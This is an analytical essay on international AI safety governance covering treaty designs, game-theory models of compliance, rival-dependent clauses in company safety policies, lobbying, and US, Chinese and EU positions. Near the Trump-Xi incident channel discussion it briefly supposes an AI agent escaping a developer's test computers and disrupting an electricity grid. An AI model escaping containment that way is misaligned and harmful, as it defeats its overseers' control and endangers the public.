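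Belfield ranked a joint project above private and purely national ones for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility. The low feasibility ranking is easy to believe, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to merge their most valuable work, and the US government would have to share some of the benefits with other countries.

### A treaty that can stop a training run

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let safety institutes decide that a training run must pause. The institutes would set and update a compute threshold. A developer above the threshold would give an institute deep access to the model, and the institute would test it at intervals during training. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much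 computing power their customers used. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure the developer paused.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues say that it could work only if both the United States and China joined. Each might be drawn to it because the other would have to pause too. But the proposed terms include no penalty for a country that stays out or ignores a decision. If the British institute decided that an American model was too dangerous and the American institute disagreed, the treaty would need a rule about whose judgment counts. Even with such a rule, only the US government could order the company to stop.

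Much would also depend on the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk. Current tests cannot establish that a model is safe, as Britain's institute acknowledged in 2024. A strict institute could therefore pause almost every frontier model, while a lenient one, applying the same treaty text in equally good faith, might accept a few reassuring test results and pause none.

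Leaving the compute threshold to the institutes looks wise, because the fixed thresholds in some treaty proposals now look too low. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 to regulate training above 10²¹ operations. By Belfield's figures, that would cover GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ operations, and would ban anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. That ban starts just above GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A government that signed the treaty today would have to outlaw models its citizens have used for years, or insist on a new number before the treaty took effect.

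### General treaty first, details later

Governments could also sign a framework convention, a general treaty that establishes aims, procedures and regular meetings but leaves the thresholds for later. They would then negotiate protocols with specific duties, and each country would decide which protocols to join.

For AI, the general treaty might commit members to prevent catastrophic harm and meet every year. Separate protocols could then cover incident reports, chip tracking and the biological threshold. A country that refused the third protocol could still take part in the first two. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose plan Scholefield and colleagues summarise, listed nine possible protocols on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making legitimate decisions about it. Under their plan, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of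 risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

Climate policy shows the appeal and the risk of agreeing on a general treaty first and adding binding limits later. Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added binding limits on emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol. A major power could do the same with AI, taking credit for signing a treaty while avoiding every duty that would affect its developers.

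A five-year gap would also be a problem, because if efficiency tripled each year, the same ability would then need about 240 times less computation. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour a framework convention, would reduce the delay by naming the likely protocols in the first treaty and setting timetables for negotiating them. They would also set up the compliance body at the start, and offer market access and shared benefits to attract members. With those additions, the convention could provide the legal framework for a certification scheme.

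The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty that covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no danger thresholds for frontier models.

### A platform under the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sets out a plan that starts from the United Nations. It lists contributors from many Chinese institutions, including Alibaba, Tencent, Shanghai AI Lab and several universities. The plan may be a fair guide to what Chinese negotiators would find acceptable, though it is not a statement of Chinese government policy. One of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-authored the certification proposal.

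Under the plan, standards bodies would review AI safety standards at regular intervals, and the major economies would be the first to accept one another's test results and certificates for high-risk uses. The two parts depend on each other. If China and the EU recognise each other's biology tests and the standard then changes, recognition should continue only for laboratories that use the new version. Otherwise a developer could choose the country with the oldest and easiest test.

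A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate the work and might later gain binding powers through international conventions. It would assess each country's compliance and publish the results. Poorer countries would have lighter duties and get help with training and equipment. In an emergency, governments would jointly suspend dangerous experiments, halt the use of a model or freeze financial flows.

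The main sanction is damage to a country's reputation. That may be enough to persuade governments that want to look responsible to report incidents. It seems far too weak to make a government halt a valuable training run, especially if officials think a rival would continue. The plan opposes export controls, so its drafters are unlikely to accept restrictions on chips as a stronger sanction. The United States, which opposes new oversight bodies for AI, has even less reason to join than China.

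### Start with a few countries or with all of them?

The best case for a small group is that it can act while the problem is still manageable. Allies already share secrets and are more willing to trust a technical judgment they cannot fully check. If the group includes the countries that make advanced chips, it also has something others need. A small group can also make a wider deal easier, because a government that blocks global talks would know the others have an alternative. For this reason, Trager and colleagues recommend pursuing a small group and a global agreement at the same time.

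Supporters of starting with all countries reply that rules on dangerous AI have to bind people who did not want them, and that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped write. The World Internet Conference warns that "small cliques" with their own standards deepen distrust and split the world into rival systems. A country outside such a group might decide that the rules exist to keep it behind, and build its own chips and models as fast as it can. Its models could then cause the same disasters the group hoped to prevent.

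Broad membership can be achieved quickly. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the international aviation organisation in little more than a month. But the Soviet Union stayed away and joined only in 1970. Other countries could tolerate this 26-year delay because an unsafe Soviet airliner mainly endangered the people on board and beneath it. A similar delay would be riskier for AI because a dangerous model could do harm everywhere within days of its release.

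Whether the United States and China join matters more than how many countries do. A group of allies without China might work as long as chip controls hold Chinese developers back, but its leverage would shrink as training became cheaper. A universal body would have great legitimacy but little effect on frontier development if either country stayed out. An agreement that began with those two could cover most frontier developers with very few signatures, but it would be the hardest of the three to verify.

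Which countries should take part may depend on the task. An incident-reporting system should be open to all countries from the start, because each additional country that reports gives the others more warning. A limit on training, by contrast, would require a few governments to restrict their own developers. Those governments will want to negotiate it among themselves, and they would probably accept a limit only if they could detect cheating.

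## Why would AI companies accept or resist common rules?

A safety rule burdens an AI company less if its rivals follow the same rule, but the company often cannot tell whether they do. The governments that regulate AI companies have the same problem.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, each decide whether to follow a rule that slows the release of new models. The points below are invented, and a higher number is better for that developer.

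| | Birch complies | Birch does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash complies** | Ash 3, Birch 3 | Ash 0, Birch 4 |
| **Ash does not comply** | Ash 4, Birch 0 | Ash 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch complies, Ash gets 3 points by complying too and 4 by ignoring the rule, because Ash then reaches customers first. If Birch ignores the rule, Ash gets 0 by complying and 1 by ignoring it. Ash therefore does better by ignoring the rule whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had complied.

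Breaking the rule gains a developer 1 point whether or not the other developer complies, so an expected penalty of more than 1 point makes compliance the better choice. Suppose the expected penalty is 1.5 points. If Birch complies, Ash gets 2.5 points for breaking the rule and 3 for complying. If Birch breaks the rule, Ash gets −0.5 for breaking it too and 0 for complying.

expected penalty = size of penalty × chance of detection

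A penalty of 5 points with a 10% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of only 0.5 points. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 30%, the expected penalty rises to 1.5 points, which is enough to deter a violation.

Existing fines look small on this scale. Suppose a point is worth $1 billion to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. California's largest fine, $1 million per violation, is a thousandth of a point, so it would not deter this developer even if the state caught every breach. The EU's largest fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the developer if it thought the chance of paying in full was more than two-thirds.

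### A third developer outside the rules

Ash and Birch now comply, because the expected penalty is 1.5. A third developer, Cedar, works in a country that has no such rule and takes some of their customers, so Ash and Birch fall from 3 points to 2. Ash could engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving to Cedar's country, where it would earn 3 points before the cost of the move. If moving costs less than 1 point, Ash leaves, and Birch then faces two competitors that don't follow the rule.

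The regulator can respond by applying the rule to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. If Ash moves and keeps selling there without complying, the penalty reduces its 3 points to 1.5, so it does better by staying. This works less well if most of Ash's customers are elsewhere, or if the regulator cannot make a foreign company pay the penalty.

Developers have threatened to leave jurisdictions over AI rules more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI argued that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, so developers could not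 avoid it by moving.

The governor vetoed that bill but signed SB 53 a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still headquartered in California, and there seems to be no public case of a frontier developer relocating to escape a safety rule. Withholding a product from one market, as Meta did in Europe, is much cheaper than relocating.

### What the game leaves out

A developer that breaks a safety rule may also damage its reputation, face lawsuits if someone is hurt, or lose customers, such as banks, that want proof of safety. These losses reduce the gain from breaking the rule, and if they total more than 1 point, the developer complies even without a fine.

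Companies' own safety policies seem to have led to some cheaper safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against weapons misuse that no law required, and it later said the cost had been reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, believes that the company's models would not have become so hard to misuse without the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the work involved many teams with other priorities, and that staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the new filters had blocked.

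A developer might also fear a disaster. Suppose Ash and Birch each expect to lose 2 points, on average, from an accident that becomes likely if either of them breaks the rule.

| | Birch complies | Birch does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash complies** | Ash 3, Birch 3 | Ash −2, Birch 2 |
| **Ash does not comply** | Ash 2, Birch −2 | Ash −1, Birch −1 |

Ash now prefers to do whatever it expects Birch to do, whether that is complying with the rule or breaking it. This version doesn't need a fine, but each developer needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

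Developers also meet again and again, since each new model is another round. Return to the first table, and suppose that if Ash breaks the rule once, Birch breaks it in every later round. Ash then gets 4 points once and 1 point per round afterwards, instead of 3 every time. If each round matters δ times as much to Ash as the one before, complying is at least as good when:

3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3

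Ash needs only a little patience to keep to the rules, as long as Birch can see a breach and later rounds still matter. With AI, later rounds may not matter. If a developer's models could do most of its research, one breach might give it a lead that no rival could ever close.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written policies that let them relax their safeguards in response to what rivals do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a rival developed or released a dangerous model without comparable protections, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done so. It would also have to announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's legal framework for California and the EU contains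 no such clause.

Google DeepMind considers rivals' models and practices in its ordinary risk assessment. If similar models are already available with few safeguards, then "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low", according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if that matches what other developers do for similar models. Neither allowance depends on a public announcement or on staying ahead of the rival.

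This reasoning makes some sense for a single release, because a strict filter on Ash's model prevents little harm if a terrorist can already get the same help from Cedar's. But one careless release could lower other companies' safeguards too. Suppose Ash and Birch both score 8 out of 10 for safeguards, and Cedar releases an equally capable model that scores 3. Under OpenAI's conditions, Ash could drop to just above 3 if it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Under Google DeepMind's approach, Birch might accept 3. If a court later forced Cedar to withdraw its model, Ash's and Birch's poorly protected models would still be on sale.

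### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it removed its unilateral commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. The commitment already had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

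Anthropic's earlier policy started from strong safeguards for future models and let the company lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. The 2026 version starts from a lower level and promises more only if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. It therefore no longer calls for the stronger safeguards when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had.

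Anthropic's main reason for dropping its flagship safety pledge was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

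The tests had also disappointed Anthropic. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Unclear results made it hard to argue for action, especially in a political climate hostile to regulation.

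Some of the safeguards may be more than any single company can achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that stopping theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or making an equally large sacrifice. The old policy therefore gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

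Critics focused on trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, said Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed Anthropic's honesty but argued that the company had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make agreements between companies and governments harder. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said in the discussion below the post that critics had given few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Another commenter complained that few people had mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

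GovAI's researchers initially disliked Anthropic's policy change but came round to it, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and thought that if the problem really requires collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Anthropic's new promise to match careful rivals is a sensible strategy for the second game, in which both developers fear a disaster. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals are being careful. Regulators or outside auditors could provide some of that information. Karnofsky is less hopeful about cooperation, and wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem". If he is right, promises to match rivals will achieve little, and only a rule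 with penalties would change what developers do.

### What companies gain from common rules

If a rule binds every developer, a cautious company can keep its safeguards without losing customers to a careless competitor. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including how much evidence of safety they require, to avoid a race to the bottom. Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits on capability is based on similar reasoning.

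Common rules would also save work. OpenAI (2026) already uses one framework for California and the EU, and a common rule could also reduce duplicate tests and incident reports. Legal certainty may matter more, because a developer commits money to a training run months before it has anything to sell and would like to know in advance which test results would stop the release.

Companies take different positions on common rules despite these benefits. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but Google and Meta did not. A company may also support common rules because they would hurt its competitors more than they would hurt it.

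### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry or its largest companies get a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. The lobbying record offers some support for a charge of capture, but mostly of a different kind from the one Sacks alleged.

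| Rules | What companies did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic obtained changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with other schemes | Law, without the broad exemption OpenAI wanted |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Technology companies and investors lobbied against it; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended version | Law, with maximum fines cut from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million |
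| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Developers had their own workshops with the drafters; Meta refused to sign | Calls for outside tests, but developers choose their own risk limits |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI had asked for federal relief from state rules; Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ban | The US Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

Most large developers asked for lighter rules, or for a single light rule in place of several, whereas a company that wanted to shut out small rivals would lobby for strict rules that cover everyone. Anthropic supported SB 53, but that law's revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from its heaviest duties. Anthropic may still have gained an advantage, because it already published a framework and had less new work to do than some of its large competitors.

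The bigger danger is that companies use harmonisation to weaken rules. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California's governor that the state should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code is backed by law, but a federal agreement could be voluntary, so a developer might have escaped California's fines by signing something nobody could enforce. In New York, Governor Hochul presented the amended RAISE Act as a common standard with California, but the amendments cut the fines by 90%. Matching state laws are easier for companies to follow, but the lower fines reduce New York's power to deter violations.

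Companies also spend money on elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group with more than $100 million. In late 2025 the group said it would oppose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, in his race for Congress. This spending is a good reason for governments to publish drafts, record who asked for each change, and pay for independent experts to take part, though it does not prove that any particular clause is bad.

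### Developers of open-weight models

Many common safety rules depend on the developer still being able to control its model after release. OpenAI can watch for suspicious requests, block a user or switch a model off. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do none of this on other people's computers, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A rule requiring continuous monitoring of every dangerous model would in effect ban releasing such models openly.

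Developers of open-weight models therefore have a stronger reason to resist, and some suspicion of rules that closed competitors favour is fair. Mistral, which has released many open-weight models, lobbied in 2023 against binding duties for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act. Open release also lets universities, small firms and governments inspect models and run them without depending on an American or Chinese supplier. But exempting open weights would leave a large gap in the rules. If regulators find a serious flaw in a closed model after 30 days, they can have it withdrawn, while copies of an open model could remain in use for years.

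A fair common rule could require the same level of safety from developers of open and closed models, but have developers of open models do more of the work before release. Under OpenAI's policy, publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment, in which testers should retrain the model as an attacker might. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that this version stayed below the company's "high" threshold. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute showed in 2025 that this made it much harder to teach small models about biological threats later, though a model could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt.

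The competitor clauses make open releases more important because nobody can add safeguards to every copy of an open model, as a rival could with a closed one. Once a dangerous open model exists, Google DeepMind could count it in every later risk assessment. OpenAI could meet one of its three conditions with almost any safeguard, since it would be stronger than the open model's. A single open release could therefore weaken the case for safeguards across the industry for as long as that model remained among the most capable.

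### Smaller firms

A biology trial or an outside audit costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If four jurisdictions each had their own rules, and each set cost a developer $2 million a year, the developer would pay $8 million a year. A single common set might cost it $3 million.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of four sets of rules | Cost of one common set |
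|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8% of revenue | 3% of revenue |
| $20 billion | 0.04% of revenue | 0.015% of revenue |

The smaller developer gains far more from harmonisation if it already has to follow all four sets of rules. If it was previously exempt, a common rule that covered everyone would cost it 3% of its revenue with no benefit. Small firms may therefore support identical rules for large developers but oppose any common minimum that also applies to them.

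Anthropic says that requirements to provide risk analyses should try to exempt smaller developers. SB 53 does this with a revenue threshold, and the European Commission does it for firms that adapt other companies' models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a firm normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 8 × 10²⁴, far more than most start-ups can afford.

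Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. A new company with an efficient training method could build a model that helps people make weapons before the company has sold anything. Governments could require the same tests for every developer whose models exceed a capability threshold, but have a safety institute run them free for small firms. Small firms would then have less reason to oppose the rule, and large developers could not use the cost of testing to keep them out of the market.

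## Why do governments guard their own rules?

A government can refuse to adopt a common rule that a developer could only lobby against. Governments usually defend a refusal by appealing to sovereignty, a word that covers at least four different concerns, each of which leaves room for a different compromise.

| Concern | What the government wants to keep | A common rule it might still accept |
|---|---|---|
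| Legal authority | The final say over its own law | A standard that its own legislature adopts and can repeal |
| Secrecy | Knowledge of what its models and security agencies can do | Tests that give a result without exposing the model |
| Economic advantage | Its companies' lead | A rule that costs rivals at least as much |
| Political values | Its own view of harmful speech and surveillance | A rule limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

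### Chapel Hill and the final say

The United States made its argument about legal authority at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Just before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, observed that the Americans wanted to stop anyone from creating a body that could write rules, rather than offer rules they preferred. Canada had signalled it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

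All the members agreed on a final statement, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, in which ministers ask each government to write its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, though members may still join international discussions. They also endorsed a longer list of aims published by the department. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* calls for governments to write new rules only where existing law leaves a gap, consider what people lose when a technology arrives late, and promote "voluntary international cooperation".

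Washington had asked for a promise to create no new bodies, but the G20 only called for preserving sovereignty. The G20 also cannot bind its members. But Stan points out that governments quote G20 language when they act at home, so Britain will have to negotiate its Manchester Compact with countries that have just endorsed this wording.

China accepted the statement too, although it was willing to object that week. It agreed to only part of a separate statement by finance ministers because of language about trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

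The concern about legal authority is partly democratic, because American voters cannot remove international officials who ban a useful model by mistake. American law also makes binding agreements hard to reach. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote.

### Secrets behind a decision

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Export controls suit a government that wants to act without explaining itself, because officials can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. A Japanese bank or a British hospital that relied on those models got no hearing, and its government had no right to see the evidence.

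Governments can have good reasons for such secrecy. Suppose American testers find that a new model can break into software used in power stations around the world. If officials share the finding, allies can protect their power stations, but the news may also leak to attackers. American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. A common duty to share test results would remove that choice, so any government with a strong intelligence service is likely to ask for an exemption.

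The exemption could easily become too wide. Officials can publish the threshold that led them to act while keeping the details of an attack secret, but the US government kept both secret.

### Keeping a lead

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This view makes economic advantage hard to separate from security. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure would want to slow only the other country, whereas one worried only about accidents might accept a rule that slowed both equally.

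American policy in 2026 followed the second approach. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reported that in April the White House accused groups based mainly in China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence.

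The same week, the United States and eight partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counts ten governments instead of nine. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

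The signatories agreed to identify infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate its protection. They also promised to guard AI technologies that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. The declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

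It belongs to a wider American initiative called Pax Silica, which began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

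The pact shows that Washington will coordinate with other governments when it chooses the purpose and the partners. Proposals to sell advanced chips only to countries with adequate safety rules would need the support of Japan and South Korea. Both have now agreed to protect chip supplies together, but their agreement is aimed at China and sets no condition about model safety. Adding one would be a large change, because some signatories joined to secure their own supply.

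### Whose idea of harm?

China's 2023 rules for public AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overturn the state. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that the government considers ideologically neutral. The EU AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which officials or companies rate people on their behaviour and treat them worse as a result.

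These differences hardly affect biology tests, because no government wants its citizens to make a pathogen at home, but they matter a great deal for tests of mass manipulation. If a chatbot gives a user the best arguments for Taiwan's independence, a European tester might call the answer informative, while a Chinese official might call it a threat to national security. Better test methods will not settle this disagreement, which is a good reason to leave manipulation out of a first global agreement, even though the EU's Code covers it.

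### How far has Washington moved?

Trump addressed Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but reports differ on what kind of AI regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead. He rejects international rules in the first version and strict rules of any origin in the second. Both reports quote him as saying that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management.

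Since Chapel Hill, American policy had moved towards voluntary promises and talks with China, but Washington still opposed international oversight. Six companies signed the White House Accord in late September. In May, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the GCSP article. In July, officials were planning to hold the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

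At a three-day summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The channel could be useful even if it never leads to a common rule. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test computers and disrupted an American electricity grid, American officials would see an attack coming from China and might assume Beijing had ordered it. A document on the website of Tsinghua University's CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that governments could misread AI-enabled incidents as deliberate escalation. A quick call might prevent that mistake, but only if the Chinese government knew about the escape, which depends on its own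 reporting rules.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out "major military actions" without human involvement. The account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not include that agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted cooperation on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

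The military pledge resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version sounds broader, but its scope depends on what counts as a "major" action, and it would not require a civilian developer to test anything. Chips remain the main source of friction. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that the new American restrictions would test the improved relationship. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

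### What China supports, and what it has not accepted

China prefers global bodies in which it has many friends. At Chapel Hill, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, backed the United Nations as the main channel for setting AI standards and described open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He also cited Xi's call for countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

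Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as its likely headquarters. The proposal focused on sharing technology, helping developing countries and coordinating national policies. It did not include inspections of frontier developers or limits on their models. At the conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

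These positions serve Chinese interests as well as the principles behind them. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so a group of American allies cannot outvote the rest. Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, which wins them users abroad. A strict rule on open release would hurt them more than most American developers, whose leading models are closed.

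China has addressed frontier AI risk more through statements and guidance than through binding rules. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its official guidance covers weapons and loss of control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that included testing their models for dangerous flaws. But as of early December 2026, China had not accepted a binding danger threshold, foreign tests of its unreleased models or restrictions on chip sales as a penalty.

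A first agreement with China would therefore have to start with incident reports and shared test methods.

### What Europe wants

The EU already has binding rules and would like other countries to adopt similar ones. European companies pay to comply with the AI Act, so they gain if foreign rivals have to pay too. The rules also give EU officials influence over an industry whose leading companies are mostly American or Chinese.

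This gives the EU a reason to support harmonisation, as long as other countries make most of the changes. The EU guards its own legal authority as firmly as the United States does. In 2014 the EU's top court blocked a plan for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because another court might then have ruled on questions of EU law. The same objection could apply to an international AI tribunal.

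The EU also depends on American technology and trade. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In June 2026 the European Commission signed the original Pax Silica declaration for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU is thus trying to extend its rules to American companies while relying on the United States for secure supplies of chips.

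### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but a pandemic or cyberattack could still reach them, and many have fewer doctors and security specialists to respond. They also fear losing access to AI. The GCSP article says that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms.

Suppose the clinics in one such country use an American model to read X-rays. A common rule then requires the developer to withdraw the model because it can help people make biological weapons. The country is safer from a pandemic, but its clinics lose a service that saves lives every week, and nobody there had a say in the decision. The country's government would find the rule easier to support if the developer had to keep a less dangerous version running or give the clinics notice where the risk allowed.

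These countries can vote in the UN General Assembly, which in August 2025 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither can impose rules on developers. Competition between the great powers may give them more influence. China offers them open models and partnerships, while 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A government courted by both powers can ask for computing power, training or a seat on a standards committee in return for its support, but it probably cannot make either power accept a limit on that power's developers.

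### Do great powers decide which rules hold?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that global regulation works only when the great powers agree. He used "great powers" to mean governments whose home markets are so large that foreign companies can hardly do without them. In 2007 that meant the United States and the EU, and today it would include China.

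Every government wants global rules that resemble its own, because its companies and voters then have to adjust less. A great power can make smaller countries adjust by offering or refusing access to its market. When the great powers want similar rules, the rest usually follow. When they want different rules, each recruits allies for its own version. An international body cannot force a settlement, so the outcome depends partly on which version other countries support.

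| | Great powers broadly agree | Great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Little conflict with other countries** | Harmonised rules | Rival sets of rules |
| **Strong conflict with other countries** | A club writes the rules and presses others to comply | A text that nobody enforces |

Genetically modified crops produced rival rules. The EU required approval and labels, the United States regulated much more lightly, and each looked for allies.

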